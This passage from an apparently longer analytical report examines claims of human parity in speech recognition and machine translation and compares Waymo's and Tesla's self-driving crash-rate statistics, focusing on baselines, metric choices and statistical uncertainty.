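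The two companies' CallHome transcripts differed most in the short words that people left out. Microsoft's transcribers dropped "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best transcriber. Stolcke and Droppo think IBM's transcribers may have done better because they had the whole conversation. They acknowledge that using isolated segments took away an advantage people had over the system, which couldn't use such context at the time. Microsoft did help its transcribers by adjusting their spelling and formatting by trial and error to fit the scoring rules, which Stolcke and Droppo describe as effectively "cheating" in the humans' favour.

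IBM's measurement of human performance is more credible because IBM's own new system failed to match it. As a competitor, IBM had a reason to dispute Microsoft's claim. But its system had beaten Microsoft's on both parts of the test, so IBM could have accepted the 5.9% baseline and claimed to beat humans by a wider margin than Microsoft had.

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best human transcriber, ten months after the original claim. Machines were improving so quickly that a forecaster who had trusted Microsoft's baseline would have dated parity on Switchboard less than a year too early. But the new evaluation left out CallHome, the harder half of the original claim, where Microsoft's 2016 system was 4.2 points behind IBM's best transcriber. This is a form of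 metric switching, and a reader who saw only the 5.1% would not have known that parity on CallHome was unresolved.

Microsoft's researchers concluded that human transcription accuracy varies with effort. In an earlier study of similar recordings, very careful transcribers disagreed with each other on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. A forecasting question about "human-level" transcription is therefore badly defined unless it specifies how carefully the human transcribers will work.

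### Whose speech the test contains

The choice of recordings can matter as much as the choice of transcribers. Apparently through an oversight, 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the data that companies use for training, and Saon and colleagues warned that their models were very good at memorising speech patterns. Stolcke and Droppo checked whether this affected Microsoft's system, and found an average error rate of 5.9% for the familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. But human transcribers, who hadn't trained on any of the speakers, had almost the same gap (6.0% and 7.7%), so the new speakers were evidently just harder to understand. Still, with only four new speakers, the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit from memorisation.

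The recordings also cover only a narrow range of speech. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The study did not compare machines with people, but both rates are well above the 5.8% and 11.0% that Microsoft reported for its system in 2016. A forecaster who took "human parity" to apply to speech in general would have badly overestimated these products.

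*Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) combined the best practices of the Microsoft and IBM experiments and applied them to Arabic. The machine's error rate was still about 3.5 percentage points higher than people's on average.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual public comparison of translation systems. In 2025, its organisers transcribed short YouTube clips with Whisper-large-v3, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, and had the systems translate the transcripts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that speech was the hardest kind of material to translate, probably because of recognition errors. This is indirect evidence that a popular recogniser still made damaging mistakes on everyday recordings nine years after the first parity claim. It doesn't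 show what the best recognisers could do, because Whisper-large-v3 was already two years old.

### Retesting Microsoft's translation claim

Microsoft made a similar claim about translation in March 2018. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that the company's system matched professional translators on news stories from WMT's 2017 test.

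"Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation" defines parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between human judges' scores for machine translations and their scores for human translations. A less sensitive test therefore makes parity easier to reach. Suppose judges really prefer the human version in 55% of comparisons. A test with 100 comparisons would detect that preference only about 17% of the time, and one with 1,000 about 89% of the time. Judges who can't spot subtle errors also make a real difference harder to detect.

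Microsoft released the translations, so outsiders could partly check its claim. They couldn't run the system on new articles, but they could show the same translations to different judges under different conditions.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators to choose between human and machine translations of single sentences and of whole documents. The translators preferred the human version for how well it kept the meaning in 46% of sentence comparisons and 58% of document comparisons, excluding ties. They preferred it for how natural the English was in 62% and 69%, respectively.

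The 12-point change in the judgements of meaning is about 2.5 times its standard error, if the judgements are independent. Läubli and colleagues explain that some errors are hard or impossible to see in a single sentence. For example, a machine might translate a company's name in two ways, and each sentence would look fine by itself. Context is only part of the explanation, because the professionals preferred the human English even in isolated sentences.

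*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), by Antonio Toral and colleagues, examined other features of the test. About half of the "Chinese" sentences came from articles translated from English. Such text tends to be simpler than original Chinese and may be easier for a machine to translate back into English. When Toral and colleagues kept only the original Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. They also found that professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did and were better at telling human translations from machine output. Some of the human translations had serious problems, so the baseline that Microsoft's system had matched was weaker than good professional work.

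The retests used the same machine translations and got the opposite result. They don't show that Hassan and colleagues reported anything false, since the translators who judged the meaning of single sentences had no clear preference for the human version. But a forecaster who wanted to know when a newspaper could replace its translators needed the results for whole articles.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) draws on these findings to recommend using professional translators as judges, showing them whole documents, testing fluency as well as accuracy, and starting from original texts. It also recommends against heavily editing the human translations, because an editor who polishes the English may lose some of the meaning.

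Later claims held up somewhat better. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) retested three translation directions in which WMT's 2019 evaluation had found machines equalled or beat people. The claims for English to Russian and German to English failed, but the claim of parity for English to German survived. Three or four cases are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and researchers probably chose to retest claims they already doubted.

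### Human translators at WMT since 2022

Machines have since overtaken many of the human translations in WMT's own evaluations. *REBEAL* (2026) looked at evaluations in which trained annotators marked and classified each error. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs. In the three evaluations from 2024, one of which included two human translations, the human translations ranked 2nd, 6th, 8th and 9th. Their quality varied widely, and the share of passages with at least one error ranged from 18.6% in one set to 86.7% in another.

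In 2025, WMT compared human and machine translations in 15 language pairs. It grouped the entries into clusters such that judges rated every entry in a higher cluster significantly above every entry in a lower one. Human translations reached the top cluster in only six pairs. Kocmi and colleagues list the human translation's position for 13 of the 15.

| Cluster of the human translation | Language pairs |
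|---|---|
| First | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese |
| Second | English to Chinese and Ukrainian; Czech to German and Ukrainian |
| Third | English to Czech and Russian |
| Fourth | English to Serbian |

Humans sometimes did much better than machines. The human Icelandic translation scored 20 points higher on a 100-point scale than that of the best machine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A single date for human parity in translation would hide these differences between languages.

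The human baseline here is one commissioned translation per language pair. Different sponsors paid for different pairs and used different agencies, so the humans' fourth place in Serbian may reflect a weak agency as much as strong machines. Other choices probably favoured the humans. The organisers used software that predicts translation difficulty to pick harder news, speech and social media texts. In the two Czech pairs, the human translators worked from speech transcripts corrected against the video, while the machines' developers received the original video and an uncorrected transcript. The humans still finished in the second cluster in both pairs.

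The 2025 results also give forecasters a reason to distrust automatic quality scores. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in all but one language pair when software did the scoring, but human judges ranked it considerably lower than the best systems. Developers can tune a system to score well with the software, so if a company reports only automatic scores, they may reflect that tuning rather than the quality of the translations.

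By 2026, WMT no longer had a human translation for every language pair. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) report in *In the Blind* that ten pairs had none, so they built substitute references by choosing and sometimes editing the output of seven models. In the human evaluation, these substitutes did as well as the strongest competing systems when the selection software had kept a leading model's translation, but up to 17 points worse when it hadn't. WMT (2026) describes the available references as machine translations that people have edited or software has selected. A company that claims to match the "reference" on such a test may only have matched another machine's translation.

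*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic metric to rank the 2026 entries, some of which came from people. Human translations from scratch averaged a rank of 13.3 over seven language pairs, while machine translations edited by people averaged 1.3 over six. If these ranks are right, typical professionals working alone have fallen well behind the best machines but can still improve the machines' work.

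This is weaker evidence than the 2025 results, because the metric may simply favour a certain style. Such metrics can also miss serious errors. When Kanojia and colleagues used two of them to pick the best translation of each document, about 145 of the 3,277 selected translations were in the wrong language, often fluent Russian where the task called for Kazakh or Armenian.

### What Time to Edit measures

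Translated, the company behind Time to Edit, criticised earlier parity claims for some of the same reasons as the academics. In *The March Towards AI Singularity and Why It Matters*, a post on the blog of its translation engine, ModernMT, the company objected that Google and others relied on a few hundred news sentences and non-professional judges. The company instead timed 136,000 professionals as they corrected machine translations for paying customers, recording more than 2 billion edits.

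The data come from real work on many subjects, and people who make corrections for a living are well placed to notice errors. With so many edits, chance variation in the average is negligible. If individual times had a standard deviation of 5 seconds per word, the standard error would be about a ten-thousandth of a second. But a large sample doesn't correct for any bias in how Translated chose it, and outsiders can't examine the records.

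Translated published its main filters. Their likely effects depend on whether a forecaster cares about the level of Time to Edit or how fast it falls.

| Filter | Effect on the average time | Effect on the apparent rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Remove sentences that needed no edits | Higher | Slower |
| Remove edits that took over 10 seconds per word | Lower | Slower, if bad translations caused many of the long times |
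| Remove large customers' jobs | Higher | Unclear |
| Keep only six well-resourced languages | Probably lower | Unclear |
| Remove sentences that resemble earlier translations | Probably higher | Probably slower |

Translated's filter leaves out sentences that need no correction, which could hide a good deal of progress. As machines improve, more sentences drop out of the average, leaving the difficult ones. Phrase's *98*, an article from a rival company, gives an example in which three of five passages need editing, and take 6, 8 and 10 seconds. After an improvement, only two need editing, and take 8 and 10 seconds. The average over all five falls from 4.8 to 3.6 seconds, but the average over the edited ones rises from 8 to 9.

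Translated removed edits above 10 seconds per word because they suggest interruptions or unusually complex text. If most of them were interruptions, and interruptions have stayed equally common, the filter has little effect on the trend. But if bad machine output caused many of them, the filter removes more edits from the early years. For example, if editing times follow an exponential distribution, in which long times become steadily rarer, the filter would make a true fall in the average from 5.0 to 2.2 seconds per word look like a fall from 3.4 to 2.1.

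Translated's average leaves out large customers, which use heavily customised systems and, according to the company, have far shorter editing times than average. Excluding them raises the average, but it probably makes the trend more trustworthy, because an increase in their share of the work can't be mistaken for an improvement in the technology. It may also hide faster progress in the customised systems.

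Translated's Time to Edit figures cover only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, for which machines have plenty of training data. *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled experiment in which 18 professionals translated the same English documents into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese, either from scratch or by correcting a machine's draft. Correcting was always faster, but the gain varied widely between languages, even among those with similar amounts of training data. Time to Edit for six favourable languages therefore can't support a forecast for translation in general. Marco Trombetti, Translated's chief executive, has also said that a perfect translation may never come for some rare languages and subjects.

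Translation firms keep a database of past work and reuse sentences from it. The filter removes any sentence that has a match there. If the database grows, the remaining sentences may become more unusual and harder to translate, which would again hide some progress.

Taken together, the filters seem more likely to understate the rate of progress than to exaggerate it. But two other changes could have made the technology seem to improve faster than it did.

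The data start with Google's older statistical system in 2015 and 2016, followed by Google's neural system and, from 2018, Translated's own ModernMT. Almost all the translators soon chose ModernMT, which learns from their corrections as they work. Some of the fall in editing time could therefore be a one-time gain from replacing a general product with one that adapts to its user. ModernMT's blog calls the progress "highly dependent" on the company's own technology, which weakens the claim that the trend measures progress in AI as a whole.

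The translators may also have become better at correcting machine translations. Translated picks them with software that considers more than 30 factors, including past performance, and people get faster with practice. The company replies that the time to check a perfect translation stayed stable and that the quality of finished work hardly changed. That is fair evidence that translators didn't get faster in general and that better editing software didn't have a large effect, but they may still have learned to fix typical machine errors more quickly.

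### Extrapolating to one second per word

Translated's main announcement describes a "surprisingly linear" trend but doesn't give the yearly averages. TNW's news article *AI translation firm unveils ‘world-first’ timeline to singularity* (2023) reports that the average fell from around 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, and would reach 1 second in about five more years. Translated says checking a perfect translation takes 1 second per word, and calls the moment when machines reach that level the "singularity".

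A fall of 1.5 seconds in seven years is about 0.21 seconds a year. At that rate, the remaining second would take another 4.7 years, until about the end of 2027. If each endpoint is off by up to 0.1 seconds, it could take from 3.7 to 5.9 years.

Other reports give slower rates. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* puts the average at around 3 seconds in 2017 and just over 2 at the time of the announcement. If the later value was 2.1, the average fell by 0.18 seconds a year and would take about six more years to reach 1 second, which matches the estimate in Translated's press release, *The Speed of Progress Towards Singularity in AI*. But the same article says that the average was falling by only "a little more than one-tenth of a second per year". At 0.11 seconds a year, reaching 1 second would take ten years, not the five or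 six that the article reports. The stated rate is probably a mistake, but a forecaster who relied on it would have predicted a date in the early 2030s.

The shape of the curve matters more than these discrepancies. A straight line can't continue forever, since it would reach zero in about 2032 and nobody can check a translation without reading it. An alternative is that the gap between the machine's average and the 1-second level shrinks by a constant proportion. The gap fell from 2.5 seconds to 1.0 in seven years, so it would shrink to 40% of its size every seven years:

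Time to Edit after *t* years = 1 + 2.5 × 0.4^(*t*/7).

| Year | Straight line (seconds per word) | Constant proportion (seconds per word) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 2017 | 3.07 | 2.92 |
| 2022 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2026 | 1.14 | 1.59 |
| 2029 | 0.50 | 1.40 |

On the second curve, machines never reach 1 second and come within 0.1 seconds of it only around 2040. But both curves fit the published numbers. The reported average for 2017, around 3 seconds, lies between their predictions. The curves differ by less than 0.2 seconds before 2022, so readers would need the yearly averages to choose between them.

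Translated's explanation for the straight line is that each step towards perfection takes exponentially more resources, which the industry has supplied through more computing power, more data and better algorithms. This is a reasonable account of the past, but it gives forecasters grounds to expect the line to continue only while resources keep growing exponentially.

It is also uncertain whether 1 second is the right threshold. That is the time for a translation that needs no changes, but Translated removes unedited sentences from the average. Because every remaining sentence needed some correction, the published average could stay above 1 second even after most machine translations were perfect.

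Perfection is also a stricter standard than human parity. The press release defines the singularity as the point where correcting a machine takes as long as correcting a colleague, and colleagues make mistakes. By Translated's count, about 10 errors per thousand words remain after a top translator has reviewed a machine's draft, and a second reviewer removes about half of them. Correcting a colleague's work should therefore take longer than 1 second per word, so a machine could match the colleague before its own correction time fell to 1 second per word.

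### What happened after the forecast

Time to Edit would now be a little over 1.1 seconds per word if the straight line had continued, and about 1.6 on the constant-proportion curve. A single new average, measured the same way, would be strong evidence for one or the other, but Translated doesn't appear to have published one.

Translated's later pages repeat the claim without new data. The undated *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft* refers to a linear decline over more than a decade and says that the singularity is approaching rapidly. *Time to Edit (TTE)*, also undated, describes the singularity as the point where Time to Edit approaches zero, although the original goal was 1 second. OKdiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (March 2026) still gave the current average as close to 2 seconds, more than three years after Translated first announced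 that figure.

Translated launched a new translation model in July 2026. Its announcement, *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), has no figure for Time to Edit, which the company had earlier called the best measure of translation quality. It reports instead that blind human judges put the model narrowly ahead of leading general-purpose models on WMT's 2025 texts, and that the model led in every subject and all 21 language pairs on Translated's own test of business translation. Outsiders can repeat the WMT comparison once they have access to the model, because the texts are public, but the more impressive result comes from the test that Translated designed.

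The missing average is weak evidence against the straight line. Translated has tracked Time to Edit since 2011, so it almost certainly has the number and could easily publish it. But translators now correct the output of large language models with different tools, and the company may have left the average out because it thinks the old series is no longer comparable. Suppose a forecaster gives the straight line a 50% chance, and thinks there is a 50% chance that Translated would stay silent if the line had held and a 90% chance if it hadn't. The missing average then lowers the forecaster's estimate to about 36%.

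The wider prediction, that machines would match professional translators before the end of the 2020s, looks much stronger than the evidence given for it. In WMT's 2025 evaluation, two years before the straight line would reach 1 second, judges preferred the best machine translation from Czech into German to a professional agency's version. German is one of Translated's six languages. WMT measured the quality of the text rather than the time needed to correct it, and the best system overall was a general-purpose model from Google. But a forecaster who had ignored the prediction because its data were hidden and its straight line was convenient would probably have expected parity too late.

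## Crash rates reported by self-driving car companies

Self-driving car companies also compare their systems with people, usually by crash rate. The comparison requires four numbers: crashes and miles driven for the company's cars, and the same for human drivers. A company can count all four correctly and still mislead readers if the figures for its cars and for human drivers aren't comparable.

### What a crash-rate claim needs

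A fair comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers uses the same definition of a crash for both. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of self-driving cars, and until 2025 that included even the lightest contact. Human drivers report much less, and NHTSA estimates that they fail to report to the police 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone.

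A company's crash rate and the human rate it is compared with must also count the same thing. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives a national example on its safety data page. In 2022 the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. A company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a fleet of average safety look almost 80% worse than average.

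The miles should also come from similar roads and cars. Freeway drivers cover long distances with few crashes, and new cars often have automatic braking that older ones lack.

California's disengagement reports, an early measure of progress, included no comparison with human drivers. Companies testing self-driving cars in the state had to report each time the system failed or the safety driver took over to keep the car safe. Dividing miles by disengagements gave a simple but poor ranking of companies. Each company judged for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety, so one that told its drivers to take over early looked worse than one that let them wait. A company could also improve its score by testing on quieter streets.

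The reports covered only test driving, so they left out a growing share of the industry's driving as Waymo began carrying passengers. Companies logged just over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo, the only company with a permit for a driverless service, had driven 61.5 million miles there since 2023.

### Waymo's own figures

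By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. The company compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
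| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, which implies about 3 crashes where 58 were expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo compares its crashes, as reported to NHTSA, with human drivers' crashes in state police records. The comparison excludes freeways and covers only passenger vehicles. Because dense districts have more crashes per mile, Waymo weights each part of a city by how much of its own driving happens there.

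For the injury row, Waymo raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. This adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo's rate is also 82% lower in the airbag row, which has no such adjustment.

Waymo publishes the identifying number of every crash it counts and its mileage by area, so outsiders can repeat its crash-rate calculation. Its researchers have also put the method through peer review. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the method to the first 56.7 million miles and found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark.

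### The IIHS study

Waymo adjusts the human crash rate upwards to account for the difference in crash reporting. In *Rise of the machines*, a comparison published in July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) instead removed the minor incidents from the self-driving cars' record.

The three researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents, then dropped those that weren't crashes, didn't happen on public roads or involved manual driving, which left 736. All three then judged from the written descriptions whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, since an ordinary car has none. They concluded that only 22% of the crashes would have been reported to the police, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver.

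Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period. Their rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

How Waymo compares with human drivers depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Its driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes, and counting all 372 would put its rate 83% above the human one. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 of them, including 39 that they marked only as "maybe" reportable. They included these doubtful cases to avoid favouring the company, as counting just the 25 clear cases would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human one. Their judgements fit the official record fairly well, since the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the clear cases, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

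Chance adds uncertainty. A count of 64 crashes has a standard error of about 8 (the square root of 64), or an eighth of the total. The 95% range for the overall reduction is therefore 60% to 75%, and the range for injuries, based on only 14 crashes, is 68% to 89%. The city results are much less certain. Their ranges in this table are based on the crash counts and treat the human rates as exact.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Difference (95% range) |
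|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% (−84% to −66%) |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% (−58% to −4%) |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% (−89% to −37%) |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% (−87% to +274%) |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% (−75% to −60%) |

The Austin result is almost useless as evidence, because one fewer crash would have changed it from a 4% increase to a 48% reduction. Waymo has since driven 21.1 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

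Adjusting for where Waymo drives barely changes the overall figure. More than half of Waymo's miles were in Phoenix, while the combined human rate gives more weight to Los Angeles, where much more of the human driving took place. At each city's human crash rate, people driving Waymo's miles would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer, almost the same as the published result.

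The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have about a one-in-three chance of having none.

### Why the two studies disagree about San Francisco

Waymo and IIHS (Teoh and colleagues) found almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but this agreement is partly luck. Waymo's injury crash rates for both its own cars and human drivers are about two and a half times as high as IIHS's, so the differences cancel out in the percentage reduction.

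Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while an IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts the rate at 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes explains only a factor of 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, because the IIHS figure covers a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo's covers the parts of the region where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense.

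Waymo estimates that its reduction in injury crashes is largest in San Francisco, at 90%. Teoh and colleagues' figures imply a 76% reduction there, based on only five crashes. Waymo's comparison comes closer to the ideal of comparing driving on the same streets, but it involves more modelling by the company. The IIHS benchmark is cruder and may well make human driving in San Francisco look safer than it is.

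Even official mileage estimates can be unreliable. Between 2023 and 2024, the government's estimate of human driving rose by 29% in the San Francisco area and fell by 18% in Phoenix, possibly because of an error or a change in state reporting. Waymo's San Francisco cars had 43% fewer crashes when compared with the 2023 human rate, but only 23% fewer when compared with the 2024 rate. Teoh and colleagues found that these changes didn't much affect their overall conclusions, but a forecaster shouldn't put much weight on the 35% figure.

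### What still depended on Waymo

Outsiders can only partly check Waymo's crash rate because the mileage comes from the company. According to IIHS, other companies don't publish enough data to calculate a rate.

Waymo's cars would match the human crash rate only if they had driven about 16 million miles instead of the reported 50 million, so the company would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold.

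The types of crash offer another check. Overstated mileage would lower every rate by the same proportion, but Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers and were hit from behind only 40% less often. That pattern fits careful driving, since a car has much less control over the driver behind it.

A pessimistic assumption is that Waymo's cars were really hit from behind as often as other cars, and that inflated mileage accounts for the whole 40% difference. The true distance would then be about 30 million miles, and Waymo's overall crash rate would still be 47% below the human rate. This check is rough because the study includes only 13 such rear-end crashes, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole result to inflated mileage.

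Waymo writes its own crash reports, and nearly all the descriptions have passages blacked out. A company could leave details out of its reports. Cruise, a rival robotaxi company, entered a consent order with NHTSA after failing to report fully on a crash involving a pedestrian. Injury crashes are hard to hide, though, because other people are present and the regulator can investigate.

IIHS also has some connection to Waymo, because Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped write a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers. Shared ideas about method could lead both groups to make the same mistakes, but the IIHS study still used its own way of counting crashes and its own human baseline.

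Some differences between the cars and the human drivers also remain:

- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag figures show a similar reduction.
- **Slow streets.** Roads with limits of 25 mph or less accounted for 48% of Waymo's crashes but only 8% of human drivers'. Nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for this.
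- **Newer cars.** A study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo, found that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims than drivers overall and 86% fewer than drivers of recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage, at least for claims.
- **Bad human drivers.** The human baseline includes people who were drunk or distracted. It is the right one for asking whether replacing today's drivers would prevent crashes, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

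Waymo's and IIHS's figures also combine many versions of the software. In Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, MIT researcher Bryan Reimer warns that today's system may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo drove more than 80% of its driverless miles after the period the IIHS data cover, so outsiders have examined only a small part of the current record this closely.

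### Tesla's "10 times safer"

Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road. In July 2025 its chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that a car using FSD was 10 times safer. The company's chair repeated the claim that November at the meeting where shareholders approved a pay package of up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, the chief executive.

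In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation of the statistics. For its own cars, Tesla had counted only crashes in which an airbag deployed, but for other cars it had used federal data on all crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. The same federal data recorded airbag deployments, so Tesla could have made a proper comparison.

For Reuters, Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, compared airbag crashes with airbag crashes and found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle. Two other researchers checked his calculation. His comparison lowered the estimated reduction in crash rate from 90% to about 67%. Benedetti stressed that even this didn't mean FSD was three times safer than the average driver.

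One reason is vehicle age, since the average Tesla was 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average US vehicle. The Swiss Re results above imply that drivers of recent models had roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Liability claims miss some of the protection newer cars give their own occupants, so the effect on airbag crashes could be quite different. But the age gap probably matters less than the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by whether a vehicle was towed.

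The type of road may matter more, because Tesla's data show that drivers use FSD mostly on highways. Suppose that people crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every 1.5 million miles elsewhere, and that FSD changes neither rate. If 80% of miles driven with FSD but only 40% of miles driven without it are on highways, cars using FSD will have 39% fewer crashes per mile, even though FSD prevented none.

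Sorting the miles by road type removes only part of the problem, because drivers also choose when to turn the system on. Reuters cites research showing that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. They may leave FSD off at a busy junction and use it on an empty street nearby, even though both count as city driving.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD creates a dangerous situation and the driver takes control ten seconds before the crash, Tesla leaves the crash out of FSD's record. But a 30-second window, in which a car at 30 mph travels a quarter of a mile, can also include crashes that had nothing to do with the system. Tesla keeps its crash data secret, so outsiders can't tell how many crashes happened between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD was turned off.

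The biggest problem for a forecaster is that a human supervises the car, so the crash rate measures the driver and the computer together. It could be excellent even if the computer often made dangerous mistakes. Former Tesla employees told Reuters about videos in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD hadn't recognised people in crosswalks. Reuters didn't see the videos, but any crash that a driver prevents this way improves FSD's statistics.

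### Tesla's new method and its defence

In November 2025 Tesla began reporting FSD separately from Autopilot, an older and simpler system meant for highways. This was an improvement, though a form of metric switching, and it lowered the headline figure from 10 times safer to seven. But Tesla still compared airbag crashes with tow-truck crashes.

Tesla didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions. On its website, Tesla acknowledges that differences between its data and the government's could skew the US average in either direction. It still calls the benefit of FSD "clear and undeniable" and says the most direct comparison is with manually driven Teslas.

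Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD on, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. TeslaMagz reports Tesla's figures as one every 2.3 million miles for manually driven Teslas with automatic safety features and one every 699,000 miles or so for the US average. FSD therefore went about 7.6 times as far between major collisions as the US average, but only about 2.3 times as far as the manually driven Teslas, which are a much better comparison.

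By these figures, FSD looks 7.6 times as safe as the average car, but a manually driven Tesla already looks 3.3 times as safe. Only the remaining factor of 2.3 could be due to FSD. If the airbag mismatch again inflates the comparison about threefold, that explains nearly all of the manually driven Tesla's apparent advantage.

Tesla has since published results by type of road. EVwire reports reductions in major collisions of 44.7% on highways, 68.8% on main roads, 49.6% on urban roads and 40.3% on local streets. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard of evidence on FSD uses manually driven Teslas with active safety features as the baseline for lane changes. If the road figures use the same baseline, they control for the age of the cars and much of the difference in roads. FSD would then be associated with 1.7 to 3.2 times as many miles per major collision, depending on the type of road.

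Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that nothing useful could be concluded from the November release. He is right about the seven-times claim but too harsh on the comparison between Teslas, which gives some reason to think that attentive drivers have fewer serious crashes with FSD on. Drivers' choices about when to use FSD could still account for some or all of the difference. The comparison gives almost no information about how soon Tesla can remove the driver.

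The safety figure was a poor guide to how quickly Tesla's robotaxi service would expand. In July 2025 Musk predicted that the robotaxis would serve half the US population by the end of the year. Reuters found that Tesla had only about 50 in Austin nearly a year after launching there, some still with a safety monitor in the front seat.

### How forecasters could have told the two claims apart

Waymo and Tesla both said their cars had more than 80% fewer serious or injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Waymo's claim deserved far more weight, and a careful reader could have seen this before IIHS or Reuters published anything.

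| Feature | Waymo | Tesla's comparison with the US average |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a crash | Same outcome for cars and people | Airbag crashes against tow-truck crashes |
| Miles included | All driverless miles on surface streets | Miles on which a driver chose to use FSD |
| Human comparison | Passenger vehicles on similar streets in the same areas | The average US vehicle |
| Person in control | None in the car; remote staff can give advice | A driver who must be ready to take over |
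| Data released | List of crashes, and mileage by area | Summary figures |
| Outside review | Papers in peer-reviewed journals | None |

Sample size would have been a poor guide to how much weight to give these figures, as it was with Translated's 2 billion edits. Tesla's 830 collisions give a standard error of about 3.5%, compared with 12.5% for the 64 crashes in the IIHS study.

Applying the same discount to every company would not have worked either. Halving both companies' claimed crash reductions would have cut Tesla's 90% to 45%, close to its later figures for most types of road, but it would have cut Waymo's 82% to 41%, about half the reduction IIHS found for injury crashes.

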